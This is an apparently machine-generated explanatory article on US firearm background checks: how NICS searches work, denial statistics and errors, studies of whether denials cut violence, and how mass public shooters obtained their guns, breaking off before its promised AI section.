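# Background checks, mass shooters who bought guns legally, and identity checks for dangerous AI

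## How does a US firearm background check work?

Before a licensed US dealer hands over a gun, a government agency searches official records for anything that legally bars the buyer from having one, such as a felony conviction. Since November 1998, these searches have run through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) operates. Checking agencies refuse hundreds of thousands of applications a year. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021*, a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of 371,000 for 2021. Yet most of the mass shooters whose gun source researchers could establish had bought at least some of their guns legally.

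The number of mass shootings depends on the definition. The Violence Project, a research group that keeps one of the main databases, records a mass public shooting when an attacker shoots dead four or more people in a public place and the killing is not part of another crime, such as a robbery. It lists a handful a year. The Gun Violence Archive lists several hundred, because it includes any incident in which gunfire hits four or more people, at home or on the street, whether or not anyone dies. Mass public shootings, as the Violence Project defines them, account for well under one percent of American gun deaths. In 2023 they killed several dozen people, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 46,700 gun deaths, more than half of them suicides.

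### One purchase, step by step

When a customer wants to buy a gun from a licensed dealer, the two must first complete Form 4473, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) requires for every sale by a licensed dealer to an unlicensed buyer. Under the current process, as ATF described it in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2026), the dealer enters the details of the gun in section A. In section B, the customer gives their name, address and date of birth and answers questions about disqualifying facts, such as whether they have a felony conviction. Answering yes to the felony question ends the sale, and lying in response to it is a crime.

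If the answers raise no problem, the dealer completes section C and contacts NICS by telephone or online. The customer must show government-issued photo identification so the dealer can compare the photo with the customer's face. ATF has proposed accepting digital identification if the dealer's state accepts it. Another ATF proposal, *Revising Non-Over-the-Counter Firearms Transaction Requirements*, would loosen the limits on sales to same-state buyers who never come to the shop.

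The dealer sends the customer's name and description to NICS without taking fingerprints. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) explains that NICS looks for records matching those details, and that FBI staff then review any match to decide whether it is the same person and whether the record disqualifies them. Searching by name is quick but sometimes matches the wrong person. In 2023, the most common reason for overturning a denial on appeal was that a fingerprint comparison showed the record belonged to somebody else.

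A background check searches three databases. The Interstate Identification Index holds criminal histories backed by fingerprints, and Davis and colleagues put it at about 82.8 million records at the end of 2021. Police use the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) at traffic stops to learn whether a driver is wanted. For gun sales, it is useful mainly for its active warrants and protection orders, and NICS could search about 7.4 million of its records. The NICS Indices exist only for gun checks and hold disqualifying records that usually appear in neither of the other two databases.

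The NICS Indices held 25.4 million records at the end of 2021. Of these, 10.9 million concerned people unlawfully in the country and 6.8 million concerned mental health rulings. Only about 60,000 concerned unlawful drug users, though the country has many millions of them. If the buyer is not a US citizen, the check also searches immigration databases.

The dealer then gets one of three answers:

- **Proceed**: the search found no disqualifying record, and the sale can go ahead.
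- **Deny**: the customer matches a record that bars them from having a gun under federal or state law.
- **Delay**: something matched, but an examiner needs more time to establish whether it is the right person or whether the record disqualifies them.

For most customers this takes minutes. ATF's figures show that 91 percent of transactions received an instant response on average from 2022 to 2024.

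A "proceed" covers one transaction and lasts 30 days. ATF wants to extend that to two calendar months because dealers keep missing the deadline. Its inspectors recorded 1,050 violations in five years. The agency concedes that a buyer could become disqualified during the second month and that no statistics exist on how often this happens. However, it has no evidence that the risk is high.

The government keeps little record of approved buyers. Federal law requires it to destroy the search record within 24 hours of a pass, according to Giffords, a gun-control advocacy group that publishes guides to firearms law. The paper forms stay with the dealers, of whom there are more than 60,000 across the country, and Congress has forbidden ATF to gather the forms into a central file.

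### What the search looks for

Ten categories of people may not have guns under federal law, by the count of the Department of Justice (2025). In plain words, they are people who:

- have a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- are under indictment for such a crime
- are fugitives from justice
- use illegal drugs or have an addiction to them
- have an official ruling of mental incapacity or dangerousness against them, or an involuntary commitment to a mental institution
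- are in the country unlawfully or, with some exceptions, on a temporary visa
- left the armed forces with a dishonorable discharge
- have renounced US citizenship
- are under a court order not to harass, stalk or threaten a partner or child
- have a misdemeanor conviction for domestic violence

A dealer also may not sell a handgun to anyone under 21 or a rifle or shotgun to anyone under 18. Many states add their own prohibitions.

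Nearly everything on the list is an action that a court, prosecutor, military command or immigration office has already taken and recorded. The mental health category is therefore narrow, and neither a diagnosis nor a voluntary hospital stay counts. Drug use is an exception because no official has to rule on it, but NICS can find it only where it has left a record, such as an arrest or a failed test. Otherwise the system relies on the customer's own answer on the form.

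The check searches records and does not assess the buyer's intent. Nobody at the FBI asks why the buyer wants the gun, calls a relative or looks at what the buyer has posted online. NICS will therefore find no match for someone who plans to kill but has a clean record.

The buyer's intent comes up only at the shop counter. Under the current rules, the dealer certifies having no reason to believe that the buyer means to pass the gun to a prohibited person or use it for a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking. This certification deserves little weight, because the shop employee may have known the customer for only ten minutes. ATF proposes to drop it as redundant, since the dealer would still certify that the sale is lawful. In October 2026, the new version of the form was still a proposal on ATF's website.

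### When the answer does not come in time

If the dealer has not received a denial from the FBI within three business days, federal law allows the dealer to complete the sale, which is known as a default proceed. The dealer may choose to keep waiting, and some states require it. Under a 2022 law, the wait can be up to ten business days for buyers under 21.

Delays mostly come from incomplete records, typically an arrest with no recorded outcome. The examiner may have to contact a courthouse to find out whether the arrest led to a felony conviction, which disqualifies the buyer, or the prosecutor dropped the charge, which does not. Giffords cites a 2020 survey in which only 23 states reported that at least 80 percent of the felony charges in their criminal history databases had a final outcome on file. Federal agencies must send their disqualifying records to NICS, but states do so voluntarily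 because Congress cannot order them to.

The FBI keeps working on an unresolved check after the third day, until the system purges the transaction at around 90 days. If it finds during that time that the buyer was prohibited from having a gun, it asks the dealer whether the sale went through. If so, the FBI refers the case to ATF, whose agents must retrieve the gun. In 2023, the FBI referred 3,139 denials to ATF for possible retrieval.

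The three-day rule therefore puts the risk of a slow answer on the public. Its defenders say the deadline protects buyers, because without one an agency could block a lawful sale just by never replying. Both points seem partly right. When records are poor, the default determines whether the system errs by allowing unlawful sales or by blocking lawful ones.

### The FBI, the states and permits

Who runs the check depends on where the shop is. In 31 states and the District of Columbia, the dealer contacts the FBI directly. According to Giffords's current list, 15 states, including California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, run all their own checks, and four more (Maryland, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Wisconsin) run checks for handguns but leave long guns to the FBI. In 2021 the FBI handled about 11.1 million applications, and state and local agencies handled about 11.3 million.

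State agencies search NICS too, but they can also search their own files, which often contain warrants, protection orders and case outcomes that never reached the FBI. This is the main argument for states running their own checks.

A state that runs its own background checks still depends on the federal databases. In November 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent intrusion into NCIC. The bureau had not publicly confirmed the breach, and it was unclear whether the intruders had altered any records. Two days later, *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to Vet Gun Buyers* (Edwards, 2026), on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reported that the hack had halted gun background checks in Washington, which runs its own.

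Some buyers can legally skip the check at the counter because they hold a state permit, often one to carry a concealed handgun, that ATF accepts as a substitute. ATF accepts these permits because a state or local agency searched NICS before issuing them. Twenty-eight states had at least one such permit in 2026. A permit can replace new checks for up to five years, whereas an ordinary check lasts 30 days. A holder who is convicted of a disqualifying crime in the third year is a prohibited person despite the permit, but the dealer will not learn of the conviction from NICS unless the state has revoked the permit. ATF (2026) has proposed clarifying which state permits qualify.

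In 2021, twelve states and the District of Columbia required buyers to have a permit to purchase at least some guns, and in some of those places they also went through an instant check at the shop.

### From 1968 to the private-sale gap

The core of the list of prohibited people comes from the Gun Control Act of 1968, which also required gun dealers to hold a federal license. Congress added the two domestic violence categories in the 1990s. For twenty-five years after the 1968 act, federal law gave dealers no database to consult. Buyers signed a form declaring that they were not disqualified, and much of the country required nothing more.

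The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993 changed this. It is named after James Brady, the White House press secretary who was shot in the 1981 attempt on President Reagan's life. From February 1994, dealers had to ask state or local agencies for a check, mainly on handgun buyers, and wait up to five days for the answer. On November 30, 1998, NICS replaced these checks, extended them to buyers of rifles and shotguns, and ended the five-day federal wait.

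Congress tied the duty to run a background check to the dealer's license, which created the private-sale gap. Someone who sells a gun without needing a license has no federal duty to run a check, whether the buyer is a neighbor or a stranger who answered an online advertisement. Federal law prohibits selling to anyone the seller knows, or has good reason to think, is barred from having a gun, but it doesn't require the seller to find out. In a 2017 study that Giffords cites, Matthew Miller, Lisa Hepburn and Deborah Azrael found that 22 percent of recent gun buyers had gotten their latest gun without a check.

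The size of the gap depends partly on who counts as a dealer, a definition that has narrowed and widened over time. A 1986 law required a license only of people who sold guns mainly for "livelihood and profit." The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 removed the livelihood requirement, so a person who repeatedly buys and resells guns mainly to make money needs a license even if it is a sideline. For example, ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) classifies someone who buys ten of the same handgun and starts reselling them at a flea market three days later as a dealer, but not someone who sells two guns from a personal collection on two separate occasions.

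In 2024 ATF went further and listed conduct that it would presume to be dealing, such as repeatedly reselling guns within 30 days of buying them. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule for the people and states that had sued, and in September 2025 a court in Alabama held that ATF had exceeded its authority. The agency now agrees with much of the criticism and proposes to withdraw the presumptions. It also reports that its field divisions never cited them in a civil proceeding, which suggests that repeal will change enforcement little. The rule may still have led some sellers to get a license or send buyers through a dealer, though ATF reports no sign of the expected growth in licenses. As of October 2026, ATF was still reviewing public comments on the repeal while appealing a court decision on the old rule (Knighton, 2026, *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule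 Decision*).

Roughly twenty states extend background checks to some or all private sales. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington require a check on nearly every private sale, usually run by a licensed dealer. Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan cover private buyers largely through state permits or licenses. Other states cover only some private sales. Pennsylvania, for example, requires checks on private handgun sales but exempts most rifles and shotguns. Elsewhere a private seller who wants a check can ask a dealer to run one, and ATF has proposed letting dealers do this without taking possession of the gun.

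### Why checks are not sales

The FBI ran about 25 million checks in 2025, the fifth straight year of decline, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. Monthly checks fell from 2.21 million in March 2026, according to SGB Online's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks Positive for Third Straight Month*, to 1.92 million in August.

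These totals are a poor guide to gun sales, though news reports often treat them as sales figures, because many of the checks don't involve buying a gun. States use NICS to vet people applying for carry permits, and some also recheck existing permit holders repeatedly to see whether anything new has turned up. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the firearms industry's trade association, publishes a count that excludes those permit checks. Its figure for 2025 was 14.6 million, as reported in Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December, Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026), so around four in ten of the FBI's checks were for permits.

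The trend in background checks can also depend on which count is used. In August 2026, the FBI's total was up 10 percent from a year earlier, while the industry's adjusted figure was up only 2.2 percent, according to Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for August 2026* (2026).

Even the adjusted number is only an estimate of guns sold. One check can cover several guns, and a denied check covers none. Buyers who use a qualifying permit need no check at the shop, and most private sales involve no check either. *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks* (Parsons, 2026) describes a rule that has also let dealers run NICS checks on their own employees since November 27, 2026. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody can say exactly how many guns Americans buy in a year.

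## Whom do the checks stop, and does that reduce violence?

After background checks, US agencies refused 371,000 of about 22.4 million applications for gun purchases and permits in 2021, or 1.7 percent, according to Davis and colleagues. From February 1994, when the Brady Act took effect, to the end of 2021, they refused about 4.8 million out of 314 million. Two groups that campaign for stricter gun laws include later FBI data in their totals. Giffords' *NICS reporting procedures* gives more than 5.1 million refusals, and Everytown Research gave more than 5 million in March 2026.

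Both groups present the total as the number of prohibited people whom the checks stopped from buying, but the data don't show that. Agencies count applications, so someone who tries three shops may count three times. Some of the applications were for permits, some of the people refused were not prohibited at all, and someone refused at a shop may still buy from a private seller the next day. The total may also be too low in one respect, since it leaves out everyone who never went to a shop because they expected to fail, and nobody has a good count of them.

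The FBI's own denials fell from about 154,000 in 2021 to 116,587 in 2023, and Giffords gives a little over 110,000 for 2024. Falling demand probably explains most of the decline. NICS ran a record 39.3 million checks in 2020 and 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data.

### Reasons for denial

Nearly half of all denials involve a felony conviction, indictment or arrest. Davis and colleagues had reasons for about 337,000 of the 2021 denials:

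| Reason for denial, 2021 | All agencies | FBI | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 35% | 49% | 24% |
| Under felony indictment or formal charge | 6% | 10% | 3% |
| Felony arrest with no recorded outcome | 5% | not used | 10% |
| Prohibition under state law | 19% | 8% | 28% |
| Drug use or addiction | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| Mental health ruling or commitment | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Domestic violence misdemeanor | 6% | 7% | 5% |
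| Fugitive or open warrant | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Protection order | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Unlawfully in the country | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 6% | under 1% | 9% |

Federal law does not bar a gun sale because of a felony arrest with no recorded outcome. Some states refuse the sale anyway, so some denied applicants had no conviction. California is more cautious with unclear cases in general and holds the sale until its examiners have an answer.

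Felony reasons accounted for 73 percent of denials in 1999 and 46 percent in 2021. Over the same period, the share of all applications that agencies refused for a felony reason fell from 1.7 percent to 0.8 percent. Felons may have learned not to apply, or growth in gun buying may have brought in more applicants with nothing on their record.

Denial rates also differ widely between states. Illinois refused 9.2 percent of applications for its purchase permit, while New Jersey refused 0.9 percent. On instant checks, Tennessee refused 5.0 percent and Oregon 0.3 percent. Applicants in Tennessee are probably not sixteen times as dangerous as applicants in Oregon. A denial rate depends heavily on a state's own prohibitions, how it keeps records and what it counts as a denial.

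### Wrong answers in both directions

In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges from people who thought the FBI or a state agency had wrongly denied them. It overturned 6,263 denials (28 percent of the challenges), upheld 12,406 and had not decided the rest by the end of the year. Applicants won about one in three of the challenges it decided.

That is a poor record, but it doesn't mean that a third of all denials are wrong, because people who know they have a felony conviction have little reason to appeal. The overturned denials amount to about 5 percent of the FBI's 116,587 denials that year. This is only a rough guide to the error rate, since some challenges probably concerned earlier denials and some wrongly refused buyers never appeal. The error rate appears to be lower among the cases that ATF passes to its agents. ATF's screening branch found that 231 of the people in 9,009 such cases,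 or under 3 percent, were not prohibited.

Denials were overturned mostly for clerical reasons. Mistaken identity, the most common, accounted for 27 percent, and incomplete state criminal records for another 22 percent. The FBI attributed 525 to a wrong decision in its own check. In roughly 1,200 cases, the person had regained their gun rights, received a pardon or had the conviction expunged. Immigration records had flagged 68 people who turned out to be US citizens.

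Mistaken approvals are harder to count, because a prohibited buyer who passes has no reason to report it. The best evidence comes from default proceeds, which are sales that go ahead when a check isn't finished by the three-day deadline. NBC News' *The FBI didn't finish over 1 million gun background checks* reported that 1,002,274 checks ran past the deadline in 2020 and 2021, or 4.2 percent of the total. The FBI eventually finished about a quarter of them and found that 11,564 buyers had gotten guns they could not legally have.

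In at least 4 or 5 percent of the late checks that the FBI finished, a prohibited person had already gotten a gun. The FBI's ordinary denial rate in 2021 was 1.4 percent. A delay is a warning sign because it means something in the records matched. If the checks that the FBI never finished were similar, another 35,000 or so prohibited people got guns in those two years. This is a guess, since the unfinished checks may differ, but there is no reason to assume the number was zero.

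Recovering the guns afterwards is difficult. During the first 13 months of NICS, 3,353 prohibited people got guns through default proceeds, and only 442 had surrendered them by the end of 1999. In 2023, ATF reported sending 2,128 such cases to its field offices, fewer than the 3,139 possible retrievals the FBI had passed on. ATF first checks whether the sale happened, whether the buyer still has the gun and whether the buyer was prohibited. Agents may have recovered fewer than 2,128 guns, since that figure counts cases opened.

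### What happens to a person after a denial

When a buyer fails a check, the dealer may not hand over the gun, and the FBI records the denial in a file that other police forces can see. Since September 2022, the FBI has also notified the police in the place where the person tried to buy the gun and, if different, the place where the person lives. It sent notices on 124,412 checks in 2023. Federal law does not require police to act on these notices.

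A denial does not take away guns the person already owns. Researchers who followed refused buyers in California had to exclude 90 people who had bought a handgun in 1989 or 1990 and then failed a check in 1991, after new state rules made it illegal for them to buy another gun.

People who fail a check are very rarely prosecuted, although lying on the federal form is a felony and the FBI sends every denial to ATF. In 2021, ATF's screening branch passed about 9 percent of these denials to field offices. In 2023, field offices received 9,009 cases, some from states that run their own checks. By the end of that year, 14 had led to a federal indictment, five to a conviction and two to a sentence. Three of the five convictions were for making a false statement to get a gun.

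Some of the 2023 cases will have led to charges later, and the count leaves out state prosecutions. Even if the final number were ten times higher, a person who lied on the form would still be very unlikely to face a federal charge. Bringing few cases is defensible because the buyer did not get the gun, and prosecutors must prove that the buyer knew the answer was untrue, which is hard when someone has misunderstood an old plea bargain. But with so few prosecutions, the threat printed on the form probably deters people less than the check itself.

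### Do refused buyers commit fewer crimes?

The most direct way to test the effect of a denial is to follow the people who are denied. Researchers at the University of California, Davis did this twice, using the state's gun sales and arrest records. A fair comparison group is hard to find because people who pass a check differ from those who fail it.

Wright, Wintemute and Rivara (1999), in *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase*, compared two groups of people who tried to buy handguns in California in 1977. The state refused those with a felony conviction but allowed purchases by those with a felony arrest and no conviction. Over the next three years, the buyers were 21 percent more likely than those refused to commit a further offense involving a gun and 24 percent more likely to commit a violent one, after adjusting for the number of earlier weapon and violence charges. The 95 percent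 confidence intervals, which show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, were 8 to 36 percent for gun offenses and 11 to 39 percent for violent offenses.

The two groups differed in a way that probably biased the comparison against the finding. People with a felony conviction should, if anything, be more likely to reoffend than people with only an arrest, yet the convicted group reoffended less. The sample was small, however. For applicants with a single earlier arrest for a weapon or violent offense, the estimated risk of a new gun offense was 2.7 times higher among those allowed to buy, with an interval from 0.4 to 19.5. That interval is too wide to show whether the risk was higher or lower for those allowed to buy.

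A 1991 change in California law gave the team a better comparison. The state began refusing handguns to people convicted in the past ten years of certain violent misdemeanors, which are crimes less serious than felonies, such as simple assault or brandishing a gun. *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants* (Wintemute, Wright and colleagues, 2002) compared 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused in 1991 with 787 people of the same ages and with the same kinds of conviction who had bought handguns in 1989 or 1990. The two groups differed mainly in the year they applied.

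Over three years, police arrested 31.9 percent of the refused group and 34.4 percent of the buyers for a new crime. After adjusting for age, sex and criminal history, the researchers found that buyers had a 29 percent higher risk of arrest for a gun or violent crime, with an interval from 4 to 60 percent. For crimes that involved neither guns nor violence, the two groups had about the same risk of arrest.

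This is the best evidence that a denial has an effect. If the refused group had simply been better behaved, or if police had made fewer arrests of every kind in later years, nonviolent arrests should have fallen too. But the groups applied in different years, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. California also began requiring checks on private sales in 1991, so a refused buyer there had fewer legal alternatives than one in most other states. Denials may have less effect where a refused buyer can go to a private seller who doesn't have to run a check.

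The rule is also imprecise. About two-thirds of the people refused under the new law were not arrested for anything in the next three years, although the group's risk was much higher than average.

Passing a check does not show that a buyer is low-risk. Wintemute and colleagues describe an earlier study of 5,923 Californians who legally bought handguns in 1977, when misdemeanor convictions did not yet disqualify them. Buyers with at least one misdemeanor conviction were more than seven times as likely as buyers with no record to face a new criminal charge within 15 years. Among men with two or more convictions for violent misdemeanors, the risk of a serious violent charge was 15 times higher.

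Newer work also finds that some people who can legally buy guns have a higher risk of violence. *Criminal charge history, handgun purchasing, and demographic characteristics of legal handgun purchasers* explains that people with long histories of criminal charges can still buy guns if none of the charges led to a disqualifying conviction. It cites evidence that buyers with a drunk-driving conviction had 3.3 times the risk of a later violent charge. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime*, another California study, found that criminal history predicted arrest for gun violence among buyers who had passed the state's check. California already bars people with violent misdemeanors from buying guns, so the link is probably stronger in states that don't.

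These findings support disqualifying buyers for more kinds of records. They apply only to people who have a record, and each added category also stops many buyers who would never have hurt anyone.

### Looking for the effect in death rates

Fewer arrests among refused buyers should, in principle, mean fewer deaths in the whole population. In *Homicide and Suicide Rates* (2000), Ludwig and Cook looked for a fall in deaths after the Brady Act. The act required 32 states to introduce checks and a waiting period for handgun sales in 1994, while the other 18 and the District of Columbia already had similar rules. If the act saved lives, deaths should have fallen more in the 32 states than in the others.

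The study used death records from 1990 to 1997 and focused on victims aged 21 or older, because gun homicides of younger people were already trending differently in the two groups of states before 1994. It adjusted for alcohol consumption, poverty, income, race, age and city living. The adult gun homicide rate fell by 0.12 per 100,000 more in the Brady states than in the other states, with an uncertainty interval from 1.12 more to 0.88 less. The study therefore detected no effect, but the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit or a modest harm.

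The one clear change was in gun suicides among people aged 55 or older, which fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6 percent. Almost all of the fall came in the 27 states that had also gained a longer waiting period, where the rate dropped by 1.03. In the five states that changed only their checks, it dropped by 0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This looks more like an effect of the waiting period than of the records search. Suicides by other methods may have risen slightly, and the fall in total suicides was too small to distinguish from chance.

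Wintemute and colleagues object that this method could hardly have detected an effect. They note that vaccine trials follow the people who received the vaccine rather than look for an effect in a whole country's death rate. Few people are denied a gun, so even if being denied removed all risk of homicide among them, the national rate would barely change.

Ludwig and Cook's own arithmetic supports the objection. They applied the result of the 1977 study to the 44,000 people whom the Brady states refused in 1996 and predicted eight fewer homicides. The country had roughly 20,000 homicides that year, so no statistical model of state death rates can detect a reduction of eight.

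The same arithmetic also limits what supporters of checks can claim. If each denial had the same effect in 2021, that year's 371,000 denials would have prevented fewer than 70 homicides. This projection is very crude and leaves out nonfatal shootings, robberies and anyone the checks discouraged from applying, but it suggests that checks can produce many denials while saving few lives.

Several other factors make the act's effect hard to measure. Gun dealers already had to record each handgun buyer's identity before 1994, which may have deterred many felons from buying from them in both sets of states. Homicide was already falling across the country when the act took effect. Traffickers also carried guns from states with loose laws into states with strict ones, so the act may have helped the comparison states as well. If it helped both groups equally, a comparison between them would show no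 effect. Ludwig and Cook could not measure this spillover.

Giffords cites a 2008 study by Steven Sumner and colleagues, which found lower gun death rates, especially for suicide, where state or local agencies run the checks than where the FBI does. This fits with state agencies having better records. But states that choose to run their own checks may differ in other ways that affect gun deaths, so the link alone can't show that the checks were the cause. Permit-to-purchase licensing, which adds further steps before a sale, has been studied separately.

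Checks probably reduce violent crime a little among the people they refuse, but no one has shown that dealer checks alone reduce homicide across the population. This is weak evidence against checks, because the expected effect on the population was so small.

### Where armed offenders get their guns

A records search should work best on ordinary armed criminals. Past offending is one of the best predictors of future offending, so many of them have a record. But they can also get guns without going through a check.

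Economists who study guns divide the trade into a primary market of sales by licensed dealers and a secondary market of all other transfers, legal or not. Ludwig and Cook estimated that the secondary market accounted for about 40 percent of the roughly 10 million transfers a year in the 1990s, and it supplied the large majority of guns that juveniles and criminals obtained. After its first sale, a gun can change hands many times. Half of the crime guns that police recovered in 1999 had first been sold at least 5.7 years earlier.

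In the 1991 Survey of State Prison Inmates, a federal survey, half of the inmates who had bought their latest handgun illegally had avoided shops because they were worried about a background check. Checks were changing behavior even before the Brady Act, since many states already had them. But among inmates who had used a handgun in their crime, purchases from licensed dealers were as common as purchases on the black market or from drug dealers and fences, so shops were a significant source of crime guns shortly before national checks began. The survey predates NICS, so it is weak evidence of how the two sources compare today.

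Critics see this as proof that checks are futile. The legal scholars James Jacobs and Kimberly Potter argued in 1995 that checks mainly push people toward private sellers and straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys the gun for someone who would fail the check. They called the policy "a sop to the widespread fear of crime."

People can avoid the check by getting a gun elsewhere, but that is harder and riskier than buying from a shop. A shop buyer picks a new gun at a known price and usually takes it home the same day. Someone who avoids the shop has to find a willing seller, may have to wait, and has no guarantee that the gun works. The seller could be a police informant or a thief. A felon also commits another crime by having the gun, and Philip Cook and colleagues argue that checks work together with the penalties for illegal possession, since both make the street market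 less attractive. These obstacles will matter little to someone whose cousin has a spare pistol, but more to an angry person who wants a gun that night and knows no one selling one.

Extending checks to private sales is meant to stop buyers from using those sales to avoid a check, but California's early experience shows how hard that is. After 1991, nearly every private sale in the state was supposed to go through a dealer. If the national estimate held there, about 40 percent of the handgun transfers in the state's files should have been private, but fewer than 10 percent were marked that way. Some dealers may have filled in the forms carelessly, but more likely many private sellers ignored the law, and the state had no easy way to catch them.

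## How did mass shooters get their guns?

Many ordinary armed offenders stay away from gun shops because they expect to fail the background check. Most mass public shooters don't seem to have this worry. In cases where researchers could trace the attacker's main gun, about 60 percent of attackers had bought it from a licensed dealer and gone through a check. A better-known figure is that 77 percent of mass shooters bought at least some of their guns legally. That figure is correct, but it leaves out a third of the attackers and doesn't show how many of the rest passed a check.

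### Who counts as a mass shooter

US law has no definition of a mass shooting, so each group that tracks them has written its own. *Describing a “mass shooting”* (Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2019) compared the main lists and found little overlap.

The Violence Project, now called the Violence Prevention Project, has data on mass shootings going back to 1966. Its founders, the criminal justice professors Jillian Peterson and James Densley, exclude shootings connected to another crime, such as a robbery, and they count a domestic dispute as one. The 2026 version covers 198 shootings by 202 people, who killed 1,410, according to Peterson and Densley's *Trends and Recommendations*.

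The magazine Mother Jones publishes a similar list, *US Mass Shootings, 1982–2026*, which leaves out gang crimes and robberies. The minimum for inclusion was four deaths until 2012 and has been three since January 2013, so part of any rise after that date comes from the rule change. The list omits the August 2025 attack on the Annunciation church in Minneapolis because fewer than three victims died.

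Two federal agencies study a wider group of attackers. The FBI studies active shooters, people who are killing or trying to kill in a populated place, with no minimum number of victims. The Secret Service studies attacks in public places with any weapon. *Fact-Checking 6 Myths About The Perpetrators Of Mass Shootings*, from the Kansas City public radio station KCUR, summarizes both agencies' findings.

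The gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety counts every shooting that kills four or more people, whatever the place or motive, so its list includes gang shootings and cases of men killing their families at home. Its *Mass Shootings in the United States* (2023) focuses on whether the attacker could legally have a gun.

The newest detailed data come from the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026). It found 370 mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024 and studied the 171 in which the attackers had shown warning signs. It counted shootings with more than one victim, whether or not anyone died, and left out gang violence and organized terrorism.

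| Dataset | What it counts | Years and cases | Finding on guns or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence Project | Four or more shot dead, mainly in public | 1966–2025: 198 shootings, 202 attackers | 77% of known cases to 2019 bought some guns legally; current summary gives 64% who "obtained" them legally |
| Mother Jones | Public attacks with at least four deaths, or three since 2013 | 1982–2026 | Most involved legally bought guns, in a 2019 count of 114 shootings since 1982 |
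| FBI active-shooter study | Killing or attempted killing in a populated place | 2000–2013: 63 attackers | Nearly 75% legally bought or possessed the gun |
| Secret Service | Attacks in public places, any weapon | 2018 | 48% had faced criminal charges beyond minor traffic offenses |
| Everytown for Gun Safety | Four or more shot dead anywhere | 2009 onward | One in four attackers legally barred from having a gun |
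| Schildkraut and colleagues | Public attacks with several victims, dead or injured | 1999–2024: 171 of 370 shootings, 175 attackers | Dealers sold 60% of the guns with a known source |

### Where the 77 percent comes from

Most people who quote the 77 percent take it from *Public Mass Shootings* (2022), an article by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Department of Justice. The article draws on Peterson's *A Multi-Level, Multi-Method Investigation* (2021), the final report on the federal grant that helped pay for the Violence Project's database.

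The 77 percent figure first appeared in November 2019. *The Violence Project Database of Mass Shootings in the United States, 1966–2019* (Peterson and Densley, 2019) covered 171 attackers and reported that "of the known data" 77 percent had bought at least some guns legally, 13 percent had made illegal purchases and 19 percent had stolen guns. Peterson and Densley could not corroborate how the attacker got the guns in 32.5 percent of cases. The 2022 article repeats the 77, 13 and 32.5 percent figures, although it updates others, such as the share of attackers with a criminal record.

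The 77 percent who bought a gun legally must be a share of the known cases, because 77 percent and the 32.5 percent whose cases are unknown add up to more than 100. Researchers had information on about 115 of the 171 attackers, and about 89 of those had bought a gun legally. That is 52 percent of all the attackers (0.675 × 0.77). If every unknown attacker had also bought legally, the share would be 84.5 percent, so the true figure is between 52 and 84.5 percent.

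If the unknown attackers resembled the known ones, the figure would return to 77 percent, but that is probably too high. Investigators can find the form from a dealer's sale within days, but a cash sale in a parking lot leaves no record, and they can't question a buyer who has died. Legal purchases are therefore easier to confirm than illegal ones and will be overrepresented among confirmed cases. Peterson and Densley also warn that the press covered some cases thinly and that they know more about recent attacks than old ones. Nobody knows how large the resulting error is.

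The 2022 article also leaves out the 19 percent who stole guns. Some attackers had several guns and got them in different ways, so the categories overlap, and a reader who sees only the 77 and 13 percent figures may wrongly conclude that theft accounts for at most the remaining 10 percent.

The Violence Prevention Project's newest figure is harder to interpret. Its *Research Summary* reports that 64 percent of mass shooters since 1966 "obtained firearms legally," but the group does not say whether that percentage includes cases where the source of the guns is unknown. If it does, the confirmed share has risen from 52 percent; if it doesn't, the share among known cases has fallen from 77 percent. "Obtained" is also broader than "purchased," since a person can legally receive a gun as a gift. Researchers could settle the matter by requesting the full records behind the *Firearms Database*,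 in which the group lists 457 guns and codes how attackers got them.

### Dealers, homes and thefts

Schildkraut and colleagues, the Rockefeller team, made the most thorough attempt to trace the guns. The Violence Project relied on open sources such as news coverage, social media and published court records. The Rockefeller team used these too, but also sent more than 280 public records requests to police forces and courts. Over 90 percent of the roughly 154,600 pages it collected were official records. It still could not find the source of 107 of the 305 guns that the attackers brought with them. Both projects are missing about a third of the data on gun sources, which suggests that further research will not easily fill in the rest.

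Counts for each attacker's main gun appear in the team's *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (2026):

| How the attacker got the gun | All guns with a known source (198) | Main gun, where known (126 attackers) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from a licensed dealer | 118 (60%) | 75 (60%) |
| Had access to it at home | 29 (15%) | 18 (14%) |
| Stole it | 18 (9%) | 12 (10%) |
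| Bought it from a private seller | 13 (7%) | 9 (7%) |
| Had someone else buy it (straw purchase) | 9 (5%) | 6 (5%) |
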